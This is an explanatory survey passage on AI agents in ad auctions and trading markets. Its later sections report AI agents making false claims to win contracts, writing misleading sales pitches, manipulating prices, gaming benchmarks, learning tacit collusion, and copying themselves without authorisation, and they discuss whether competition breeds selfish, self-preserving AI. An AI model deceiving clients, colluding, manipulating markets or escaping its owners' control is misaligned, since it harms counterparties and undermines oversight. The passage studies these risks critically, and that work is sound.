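According to the paper's abstract, responding quickly gives a 10 to 30 times advantage. In the table, the first offer won 12 to 14 times as often as the third, wherever the third won at all. The smallest advantage in the paper is well below the abstract's range. When GPT-4.1 looked for contractors, it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The first offer clearly has an advantage, but the exact size is uncertain, partly because these percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth and so may each be based on as few as 15 purchases.

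Bansal and colleagues conclude that even a better offer has little chance if it arrives late, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a companion test of whether buyers favoured businesses near the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the test of arrival order also used identical businesses, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first offer. Another of their experiments gives the conclusion some indirect support. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that buyers with more results contacted less suitable businesses and accepted their early offers, but they did not test this explanation separately.

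They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell, which could start an arms race. In their own market, no agent learned from earlier sales and no owner replaced a slow agent. They measured the reward for speed, but the arms race is a forecast of how owners would respond. Developers have since released newer models, which may be more likely to wait.

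An early offer can affect prices even if nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models on both sides of a trading market and found that the first offer anchored later ones. Agents on the opposite side opened close to it, although the rules did not require it, and most later improvements were one cent. An agent that opens with an ambitious price may therefore shift the whole negotiation in its favour.

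Agents gain nothing by answering first if the buyer has to wait for a deadline before choosing. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants' agents submit offers at the same time, without seeing one another's, and a simulated customer takes the offer that is best for it. This is a sealed-bid auction with a deadline, much like the auction for an ad impression.

### The value maximiser's problem

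In advertising auctions, an agent is aggressive if it bids more than a profit maximiser would. In a second-price auction, that means bidding above the impression's value. Such bids are the correct solution to the problem that many advertisers set their autobidders, even though they look like mistakes.

A value maximiser with a limit on its return on spending solves this problem:

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ, subject to Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ Σ pⱼ

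Here xⱼ is 1 if the agent wins impression j and 0 if it loses, vⱼ is what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and pⱼ is what the agent pays. The required return, τ, is the average value that each dollar of spending must bring in. If τ is 1, the agent may spend up to the total value of what it wins. A profit maximiser would maximise Σ (xⱼvⱼ − pⱼ), which counts every payment as a cost. For the value maximiser, payments matter only for the spending limit, and the only use for money left under that limit is to buy more impressions.

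In a second-price auction, the agent's bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so it only has to choose which impressions to buy at the prices its rivals have set. It should start with those that offer the most value per dollar and continue until its average return falls to τ. Suppose τ is 1 and the last impression it can afford costs $1.50 per dollar of value. The agent should then buy every impression priced at up to 1.5 times its value, and it can win exactly those by using 1.5 as a uniform bid multiplier, which means bidding 1.5 times the impression's value in every auction.

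For τ = 1, the formula that Aggarwal and colleagues derive is

bid = (1 + 1/α) × value

where α is the extra value the agent could win if its owner let it overspend by one dollar. At a multiplier of 1.5, the last impression overspends by 50 cents for each dollar of value. Another dollar of overspending would therefore buy $2 of value, so α is 2 and 1 + 1/2 gives 1.5 again. The agent can't know rivals' bids in advance, so in practice it estimates α from past auctions and corrects it with a control loop. The loop described earlier for a limited budget pushes bids below value. A return limit on its own pushes them above it.

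### Two slots, two kinds of bidder

Suppose an agent can bid in second-price auctions for two ad slots, each worth 10 to its advertiser. The highest rival bids are 4 for slot A and 14 for slot B, and each bid equals the slot's value to the rival who made it.

If two ad slots are each worth 10 to an advertiser, and slot A's price is 4 and slot B's is 14, a profit maximiser bids 10 for each and wins only slot A. A value maximiser that only has to keep its total spending within the total value it wins (τ = 1) can bid 15 for each. It wins both slots and pays 18 for 20 of value.

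| | Profit maximiser bids 10 | Value maximiser bids 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Value the agent wins | 10 | 20 |
| Amount it pays | 4 | 18 |
| Its profit | 6 | 2 |
| Profit of the rival for slot B | 4 | 0 |
| Platform's revenue | 14 | 18 |
| Total value of both slots to their winners | 24 | 20 |

The value maximiser loses 4 on slot B and covers the loss with its profit on slot A. It also takes slot B from a rival advertiser who valued it more, so total value falls from 24 to 20. The agent and the rival each end up 4 worse off, and the platform earns 4 more.

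The agent can bid more aggressively for some impressions when it buys others cheaply, so stronger competition for the cheap ones leaves a value maximiser less to spend on overpriced ones. If the rival for slot A had bid 8, the two slots would have cost 22 together, more than their combined value, and the agent could have bought only one.

### How much value auctions can lose

Economists measure these losses with liquid welfare, the total amount advertisers would be willing to pay for the impressions they win. For each advertiser, this is the total value it wins divided by its required return, or its budget if that is smaller. The price of anarchy is the highest possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means that half the possible liquid welfare could be lost. In the two-slot example, the ratio is 24/20, or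 1.2.

In a more extreme example, the ratio gets close to 2. Slot A is worth 10 to the agent and has no rival bidders, while slot B is worth 1 to the agent and 10 to a rival. By bidding 11 times value, the agent wins slot A for nothing and slot B for 10, so it spends 10 to get 11 in value. The best allocation would have produced 20, or 1.82 times as much. The ratio approaches 2 as slot B's value to the agent approaches zero. The ratio can't exceed 2 in this kind of auction, roughly because the agent has to pay at least what the displaced rival would have paid, and its total spending can't exceed the value it wins.

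Aggarwal and colleagues collect the known bounds, which mostly apply to value maximisers with return limits.

| Auction | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Second-price, with uniform multipliers | 2 |
| First-price | 2 |
| First-price, with some profit maximisers among the bidders | About 2.19 |
| First-price, with uniform multipliers | 1 |
| Two-bidder auction in which a close second-highest bid sometimes wins | About 1.9 |
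| The same, with winners paying their own bids | About 1.8 |
| Generalised second-price | No upper limit |

The generalised second-price auction prices several positions on a page roughly as Google's search advertising does. The bound of 2 for second-price auctions also holds for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which sells several positions and charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because it takes part.

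Platforms can reduce the worst-case loss if they know roughly what impressions are worth. For example, if a platform's estimates are always between 80 and 100 per cent of the true values, using them as minimum prices in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction lowers the bound from 2 to 1.2.

Worst-case welfare bounds are a poor guide to how auctions ordinarily perform. Deng and colleagues, whose simulations the survey summarises, compared three auction formats on artificial data modelled on real ad auctions. First-price auctions produced the most welfare. The generalised second-price auction came next, although it has no worst-case bound, and beat the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which has one. The bounds also assume that bidding reaches an equilibrium, which may not happen. Even with simple control loops, three autobidders can push one another's multipliers up and down in an endless cycle.

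### Who selects for value maximisers

Which of the two agents in the example an owner keeps depends on how the owner measures performance. The value maximiser makes more sales within the spending limit, 20 against 10, but the profit maximiser earns more profit, 6 against 2, and more value per dollar, 2.50 against about 1.11.

The people in a company who set the advertising goal are often not the people who buy the ads. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one explanation of how this split turns buyers into value maximisers even if the company wants profit. The two departments have slightly different interests, so the one that sets the goal reduces its risk by asking for as many sales as possible within a clear limit, which is easy to check. An outside agency paid a percentage of spending has a further reason to like this goal, because it would earn its fee on spending of 18 instead of 4.

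The platform also gains when value maximisers spend right up to their limits, because its revenue then equals liquid welfare, the total advertisers are willing to pay under the limits they set. A platform that supplies autobidders therefore has a reason to build and recommend value maximisers.

Some advertisers may have good reasons to choose a value maximiser, even though it buys some impressions at a loss. Perlroth and Mehta, whose work the survey also covers, study a platform that can change its auction rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the minimum price. In their model, a profit-seeking advertiser prefers an agent with an average target to one that compares the cost and value of each extra purchase. If the platform removed the target-based agent, its revenue would fall because advertisers would bid far below what the impressions are worth to them.

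Others may not notice the losses. A report of 20 in value for 18 in spending looks profitable, but the average hides the 4 lost on slot B. To find that loss, the advertiser would also have to run the campaign with a tighter target and compare the totals. Spending would be 4 with the tighter target and 18 without it, while value would be 10 and 20, so the extra 14 of spending bought only 10 of value. A real campaign with a few sales a week might need months to distinguish such a difference from chance.

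A tighter target can also correct the problem, but only while prices stay the same. With a required return of 1.2, the agent in the example can't buy both slots, because it would need 21.6 of value to justify spending 18. It buys only slot A, and its profit returns to 6. If the rival for slot A later drops its bid from 4 to 2, both slots together cost 16 and require only 19.2 of value, so the agent starts buying slot B at a loss again, even though its target and software haven't changed.

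The same averages can mislead an advertiser who is choosing between platforms. Aggarwal and colleagues report that total sales are highest when one more sale costs the same on every channel. Suppose search ads cost $10 per sale on average but $40 for the latest sale, while video ads cost $15 on average and $20 for the latest. Moving $40 from search to video would lose about one sale and gain about two. An advertiser who compares averages would move the money the other way, rewarding the search agent for its cheap early sales even though it overpaid for its latest ones.

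## Self-interest: whose interest, and whether competition favours it

People call AI agents selfish in three different senses. A sniper makes money for its owner at another firm's expense. An autobidder that buys extra sales at a loss improves its own reported results but loses its owner money. A program that spent its trading profits on servers for copies of itself would be working only for itself. People arguing about whether competition breeds selfish AI often shift between these meanings.

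### The owner, the score and the agent itself

Agents often serve their owners at other people's expense. The bot that buys 200 shares from firm B at a stale price earns its owner $16, and firm B loses the same $16. An autobidder can do the same by draining a rival's budget. Suppose ten ad slots come up one after another in second-price auctions. Each is worth $10 to the travel agency, which has $20 left, and $1 to the shoe shop. If the shop's agent bids $1 each time, the agency wins all ten slots for $10. If the shop's agent bids $9.90 instead, the agency pays $19.80 for the first two and has 20 cents left. The shop then wins the other eight for 20 cents each and makes a profit of $6.40. This strategy is risky, because if the agency bids less than $9.90 on the first slot, the shop wins a slot worth $1 to it and pays whatever the agency bid.

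An agent can also raise its own score, the number by which its owner judges it, while the owner loses money. Suppose the pension fund sells 200,000 shares and compares its average price with the market's average for the day. Its execution algorithm sells so quickly that it gets only $19.50 a share while everyone else trades at $20.00, and its sales make up 80 per cent of the day's volume. The market average is then $19.60, because it mostly reflects the algorithm's own sales. The fund has lost 50 cents a share, or $100,000, but the comparison shows a shortfall of only 10 cents a share.

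An autobidder can improve its score by bidding to show ads to people who would have bought anyway. If a regular customer clicks on an ad on the way to the shoe shop's checkout, the ad gets credit for the sale and the shop pays for a click it didn't need. The platform that supplied the autobidder earns money from that click, so the agent's apparent self-interest may be the supplier's interest.

To preserve or spread itself, a trading bot might conceal losses so that its owner doesn't shut it down, or an autobidder might sabotage a test against a rival product. An agent that is only a bid multiplier and a rule for adjusting it can do neither, because nothing in it represents the agent or the possibility of replacement. Simple programs lack what the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call "situational awareness", a conception of what they are, how people trained them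 and how they affect the world. Boudry and Friederich would call an agent with this awareness selfish if its own continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

The AI Safety Book, a textbook, defines selfishness more broadly, as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. This requires no goals, so an autobidder that advertisers keep because its reports overstate its results would count as selfish. Boudry and Friederich object that one could just as well say that cocker spaniels' genes use floppy ears to manipulate breeders. They consider such descriptions misleading, though not strictly wrong, when people do the selecting.

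### The case that competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He uses the broad definition of selfishness and starts from Lewontin's three conditions: AI systems differ, some do better than others, and people keep and copy the ones that do well. He mentions advertising and securities trading among the jobs that companies already give to AI.

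Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet these conditions but think this proves little, because populations can meet them to very different degrees. In most of biology, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. Engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from unrelated products, so the lines of descent become tangled. This makes it harder to predict the future of AI from biology, but profitable traits can still spread. When one trading firm copies another's networking trick into all its bots, the trick spreads faster than genes do. Evolution may also continue when changes are made with foresight. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) suggests that a form of it may emerge as AIs design their own successors, with traits depending on how well earlier AIs designed and propagated their descendants.

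Hendrycks argues that selection usually favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where animals return favours. Hendrycks expects neither kinship nor reciprocity to protect people from AIs much more capable than them.

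Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as the evolution of lions does, yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because his argument begins with any selection that meets the conditions but its conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Their test is who controls reproduction, and by that test nearly all market agents count as domesticated. A trading firm decides which of its programs to run, and Google decides which version of Smart Bidding its customers get.

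This is a good objection to the idea that markets will select for agents with a drive to survive, but it is much less reassuring about agents that serve their owners ruthlessly, as Boudry and Friederich recognise. They warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A trading firm selects agents for profit, and some of that profit comes from other traders' losses.

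Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken owners' restraint. In one example, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Suppose an illegal trade would earn $10,000 and carries a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 fine. The fine costs $5,000 on average, so the trade still makes an average profit of $5,000. A firm with the strict instruction gives up that profit on every such trade, while less responsible rivals can use it to grow. If the chance of a fine rises to 3 per cent, the trade loses $5,000 on average, and the strict instruction becomes more profitable.

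Boudry and Friederich also expect pressure in the other direction, because people will try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful AI, sometimes to an annoying degree. That pressure protects the people who choose the agent, since an advertiser can drop an autobidder that wastes its money. But the travel agency whose budget the shop's autobidder drained has no say in which autobidder the shop uses, and may never learn why its slots became so expensive.

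### What owners can select against

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, raised further objections to the comparison with domestic animals in a 2026 article on what they call evolvable AI. Boudry quotes and answers them. One objection is that nobody is in overall charge. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select among the results, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that countless separate farmers and breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds. If people select for many different things, AI should be less likely to converge on one selfish type. In trading, however, nearly all owners select for profit, so their independent choices could well push in the same direction.

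Müller and colleagues also object that people breed animals for superficial traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, but will breed AI for cognitive ability, where people must keep an advantage to stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so the comparison suits a forecasting model, which only outputs a number, better than a language-model trader that can move money, write to its owner and operate other software.

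Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Darwin noticed a similar limit on animal breeding, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A trading bot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous loss each day would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without one.

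Owners can therefore select against open disobedience much more easily than against the ability to look good on the measure they use. An execution algorithm that lowers the benchmark it is judged against will stay in use until someone compares its prices with another benchmark.

Selection could also do harm without making agents selfish. Ramsey and Tao argue in a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science* that selfishness is not what makes evolutionary AI dangerous. The token market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated fits that view, since it filled with agents that gave mostly wrong answers and pursued no interest of their own.

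### Training a model to sell

Advertisers already use language models to write ads and plan campaigns, and an ad that misleads customers may sell more. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for sales makes a model less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers, all GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on the pitches and each chose one.

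In one version of the training, El and Zou kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to produce similar ones. In the other, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. The table gives results for products that were not in the training data.

| Model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches |
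|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased Llama's sales by 6.3 per cent increased misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent. The other version increased misleading pitches by 14.0 per cent, or about three more per thousand, and increased sales slightly less. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

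Deception can't explain most of the extra sales. El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the untrained Llama and the version trained on comments, and people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. If 2.6 per cent of its pitches were misleading and every one of them won, they would add only 1.3 percentage points to an even split. Unless GPT-4o's checks missed a great many false pitches, the other 4.9 points must have come from accurate ones. Qwen's results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that deception increases sales, because its misleading pitches rose by 57 per cent in one version of the training while its sales hardly increased.

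Deception looks more like a correlated trait, one that increased as the models learned to write livelier pitches. El and Zou found a similar pattern in most of their other tests, which covered election messages and social media posts, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and misbehaviour type. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts written to attract engagement, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent of posts after training on comments, while Qwen's share rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

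Simulated customers chose between sales pitches, and a single model learned from their choices. This is learning by one agent, not selection among agents, because nobody copied the better model or discarded the worse one. It bears on the owner's self-interest, since the seller gains and the customer ends up with the wrong watch case. A firm that selected among models by sales alone would have picked the trained Llama, and with it a slightly higher rate of misleading pitches.

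### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stronger reason to lie. In its 50 scenarios, two language-model agents competed for a client's contract, in industries from technology consulting to retail. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, limits, costs and timetable. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents told it. An auditor, also GPT-4o, saw the private profiles as well and marked false claims.

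After a bidding session, the agent reviewed what it and its opponent had done and rewrote its own instructions once. The table compares results before and after the rewrite for agents whose instructions didn't explicitly permit deception.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
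| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Before any rewrite, the agents in Ying and colleagues' study already made false claims in 88 per cent of sessions on average, compared with 94 per cent afterwards, although the paper concludes that deception emerges as agents evolve. The share of contracts they won rose much more, from about 6 per cent to 37 per cent. Deceptive content also spread from 48 to 63 per cent of turns, and the extra false claims may have won some contracts. The agents may also have become more persuasive in general, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

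The comparison with honest strategies is even harder to interpret. When Ying and colleagues steered agents towards honesty as they rewrote their instructions, Gemini won every contract. But it also made more than five deceptive claims per session, against about 3.7 for agents that rewrote their instructions without guidance. Ying and colleagues describe this as rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Gemini's success is therefore poor evidence either that honest bidders can win or that honesty is a handicap.

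Better evidence that deception helps agents win comes from a test of whether instructions developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Qwen won all nine with instructions it had written under guidance to deceive, and 67 per cent with those it had written under guidance to be honest. False claims about experience or delivery times transfer more easily because they work in almost any industry, whereas an honest bid has to fit the particular job. Agents also seemed to deceive deliberately. When Gemini had no guidance, its private reflections showed a decision to deceive in 80 per cent of turns.

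The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Testing whether deception is stable in this sense takes a population and many generations. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that these agents evolved individually, by rewriting their own instructions. As in El and Zou's experiment, no agent left more copies than another.

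The false claims served the bidder's owner at the client's expense, at least on the day of the award. But the agents' score counted contracts won, whether or not anyone could do the work. An owner who wins a job it can't finish may have to refund the client and lose future business, in which case the agent has raised its score but harmed its owner. A firm that ranked its sales agents by signed contracts would keep agents that lie longer than a firm that waited to see which contracts made money.

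### Manipulating prices

Trading agents can mislead without words, because other traders treat prices as information. In 2023, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated a market whose trade prices were used to calculate a benchmark. One trader also held outside contracts whose value depended on that benchmark. They trained this trader with deep reinforcement learning, and it learned to push the benchmark in its favour. It earned less from its trades than it otherwise would have, but gained more on the contracts.

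That is again learning by one agent on its owner's behalf. A firm that ranked its bots by trading profit alone would have dropped this one, while a firm that counted everything it held would have kept it. The same manipulation can therefore die out or spread depending on which profits the owner counts.

Later simulations involve several learning traders at once. Goldstein describes research with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which trading algorithms learned to manipulate prices together. The researchers used "coupled" Q-learning, a more advanced version that lets an agent anticipate events and plan for them, whereas simple Q-learning agents only react to past results. The simulated market also contained momentum traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

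Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $20.00 to $20.10. Traders who competed only on the news would stop buying at about $20.10. The planning agents keep buying and push the price to, say, $20.20. Momentum traders see the rise and buy, the agents sell to them near the top, and the price falls back to $20.10. The momentum traders paid up to ten cents too much for each share. Goldstein reports that the agents learned this pattern without communicating, and that it made prices more volatile and fragile. The simpler, reactive agents did not produce this pattern.

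The researchers made profit the reward for their Q-learning agents, which have no use for money themselves. Goldstein writes that the algorithms manipulate prices for "their own profit motives", but in a real market the profit would go to the agents' owners. The momentum traders bear the cost. Several agents learned in the same market, but nobody replaced unsuccessful ones, so this experiment doesn't show selection either.

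Selection might well keep such agents if they were already in use, because manipulation raises the profits that owners measure, although possible penalties would make it less valuable. But if momentum traders lost money repeatedly and left the market, the planning agents would have nobody to sell to at $20.20, so manipulation, like aggressive trading, might never take over completely.

Goldstein argues that findings of this kind should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm doesn't behave differently when it is being watched in a laboratory. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one, where traders change their habits and supervisors look for suspicious trades.

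The same logic applies to spoofing, the placing of orders that a trader intends to cancel. If large orders move other traders' prices before anyone accepts them, an agent rewarded only for profit can learn by trial and error that placing and cancelling them pays, without needing a concept of deception.

### Could an agent start to act for itself?

In each of these experiments, researchers gave the agents a goal, whether customers, contracts or profit, and the agents found harmful ways to pursue it. None of the experiments produced an agent with aims of its own or studied agents in a real market.

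An agent might come to protect itself even without selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an earlier published version of Boudry's essay, describes the usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, that a sufficiently intelligent system may value survival because it helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Likewise, a trading agent told to maximise profit for the year would earn nothing after a shutdown in June. Boudry thinks the argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related, and considers selection the better-proven route to selfishness.

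On that route, a clever agent might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because an agent must already be selfish to have anything to hide. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would also have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

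Selection on scores may offer a way round the circle. If owners keep the agents with the best reports, they may favour those that conceal losses, even before any agent has a motive to survive. How far this could go depends on who keeps the records. A brokerage records each trade and balance regardless of what a language model writes to its owner, so a trading agent would have trouble hiding a loss for long. An advertiser would find hidden losses harder to detect, because nobody can directly observe which customers would have bought without the ad.

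Markets could also reward something that looks like self-preservation, because a profitable agent grows faster when its owner leaves the profits in its account. An agent whose monthly messages to its owner happened to discourage withdrawals would control more and more money, even if it didn't aim to. Language-model traders can write such messages, but none of the experiments above tested whether owners respond to them.

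A much larger change would come if agents could copy themselves without anyone's permission. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among superintelligent AIs in this state could be a grave danger. A feral trading agent would need an account that nobody else could close. A cryptocurrency wallet would suit it better than a brokerage account, because a program that holds the wallet's key can spend the money without a bank's approval. The agent would also have to trade well enough to pay for its own computers and other bills, which most of the models in the live contests did not do. If it managed all this, profit would directly determine how many copies ran, and there would be no owner to remove the ones that misbehaved.

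Müller and colleagues think AI is close enough to this to justify immediate regulation. They cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that systems that have them could then evolve. Because the worst outcomes include the collapse of society, they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

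Boudry also supports measures against self-replicating AI and thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, but disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how soon this will happen and how bad it will be. Boudry regards apparent deception by today's models largely as imitation of the human writing they learned from, and expects a feral AI to behave like a computer virus, with neither it nor its defenders winning the arms race permanently. Müller and colleagues fear that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour those that evade them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

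Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for how close an agent is to reproducing on its own. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines both the model and the system around it. For a trading agent, that could mean checking whether it can open accounts, pay for servers, edit its own instructions and start copies of itself without approval. An agent that can edit its instructions but trades only in an account its owner can empty is still far from escaping its owner's control.

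## Collusion among bidding algorithms in ad auctions

An agent can sometimes serve its owner well without competing against other agents. If two rival advertisers' agents both bid low, both advertisers pay less, and the publisher and the ad platform earn less. Bidders collude when they coordinate to hold prices below the competitive level. Low prices alone don't prove collusion, because they can have other causes.

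Suppose a shoe shop and a boot shop compete in thousands of auctions a day for impressions worth 1 to each of them. Their bids could stay low for several reasons. The owners could form a cartel by agreeing to bid 0.05. Each shop's bidding agent might instead bid low because the other would respond to a higher bid with a bidding war. This is tacit collusion, in which agents keep profits above the competitive level through their reactions to one another, without agreement or communication. The agents might also have learned badly and never discovered that a slightly higher bid would win every auction. Or both shops might use the same advertising agency or bidding tool, which can take one client's bid into account when setting the other's.

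*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reviews work by Calvano and colleagues that calls low competition "genuine" collusion if retaliation sustains it and "spurious" if it occurs because the agents have explored too little. Both kinds can reduce the seller's revenue by the same amount. A researcher who controls the agents can distinguish the two by making one agent bid higher in a single auction. If the other agent retaliates and both later return to low bids, the collusion is genuine. If the first agent just profits from outbidding the other, the collusion is spurious, because the agents had failed to learn that higher bids were profitable.

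### An index of collusion

Economists often measure collusion by comparing the agents' profit with two benchmarks:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if agents earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In the auctions that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated, two bidders with a value of 1 each earn 0.025 per auction at the competitive bid of 0.95. In a cartel, both would bid 0.05, the lowest bid allowed, and each would win half the time, earning 0.475 per auction. Average revenue in the simulated first-price auctions was 0.24, which left 0.76 for the bidders, or 0.38 each. The index is (0.38 − 0.025) / (0.475 − 0.025), or about 0.79.

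The result depends slightly on the benchmark. In *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, a short survey of this research, Banchio and Skrzypacz also count two bids of 0.90 as a competitive equilibrium in the first-price auction. With that benchmark, the index is 0.78.

### What retaliation could achieve

In theory, patient bidders could sustain a bid of 0.05 in either auction format by threatening to bid 0.95 forever if anyone bid higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at 0.05 is worth 0.475 / (1 − 0.99), or 47.5. Bidding 0.10 earns 0.90 immediately but only 0.025 per auction afterwards, for a total of about 3.4. The threat works if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction or 0.51 in the second-price auction, so the format makes little difference.

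Bidders could also take turns winning. This is much easier in a second-price auction, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only the other bidder's 0.05. The other bidder could at best tie at 0.95, for an average profit of 0.025. Taking turns therefore requires a discount factor of only 0.03, compared with 0.63 in a first-price auction. In the simulations, however, second-price auctions were less prone to collusion than first-price auctions, contrary to this reasoning.

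### How two Q-learners end up with low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each auction format, with a million auctions per simulation. Their agents kept no record of past auctions except their lists of estimates, so they could not plan a punishment. In second-price auctions, the agents always ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the final bids varied widely between simulations but were usually far lower, and the two agents' bids matched.

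The low bids come from a cycle. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each then wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.

1. The shoe shop's agent tries 0.35 at random, wins and earns 0.65. After a few such trials, it switches to 0.35.
2. The boot shop's agent now loses whenever it bids 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls until others look better, and it starts to try them.
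3. If it settles on 0.35, the agents tie and each earns 0.325 on average. The shoe shop's estimate for 0.35 falls, because the agent had formed it while winning every auction.
4. Neither agent has bid 0.30 for a while, so their estimates for it are out of date and still partly reflect the time when both earned 0.35. Both are inclined to go back, and if they do so at about the same time, the cycle begins again.

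The boot shop's agent may instead jump to a bid above 0.35 in the second step, and then the shoe shop's agent starts losing and has to search. But in a first-price auction, the winning agent always gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. An agent that wins at 0.60 against a bid of 0.30 earns 0.40, and could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35. So when the agents next make the same bid, that bid tends to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

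Banchio and Skrzypacz also found evidence against two other explanations. The first is that agents bid competitively in second-price auctions because these have a dominant strategy, which might be easier to learn. But agents also reached the competitive level in hybrid auctions, which have no dominant strategy and where the winner paid mostly the second-highest bid and a little of its own. The second is that random experiments rarely find a profitable higher bid in first-price auctions. When both agents bid 0.35, for example, winning with a bid above 0.65 earns less than sharing the wins. Limiting the experiments to one step up or down removes this difference between the auction formats, but it hardly changed the results. An artificial push towards low bids, by contrast, brought bids below the competitive level even in second-price auctions.

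The agents in first-price auctions do not settle permanently on a bid unless they stop experimenting. In a simulation of 100 million auctions with constant exploration, they kept moving among several low bids. They also rarely reached the cartel's bid of 0.05, because a bid that low almost never wins while the other agent is still trying bids at random. When the agents could also bid zero or less, which amounts to staying out of the auction, 0.05 won more often during this early phase, and the agents then coordinated on it more often.

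A minimum price of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but did not restore competition. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

### Why feedback can restore competition

The fourth step of the cycle depends on out-of-date estimates. Feedback like Google's, which reveals the lowest bid that would have won, keeps every estimate current. When both agents bid 0.35, they can work out that 0.30 would have earned nothing and 0.40 would have earned 0.60, so they raise their bids instead of lowering them again. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, bids with this feedback rose to about 0.90, close to the competitive level.

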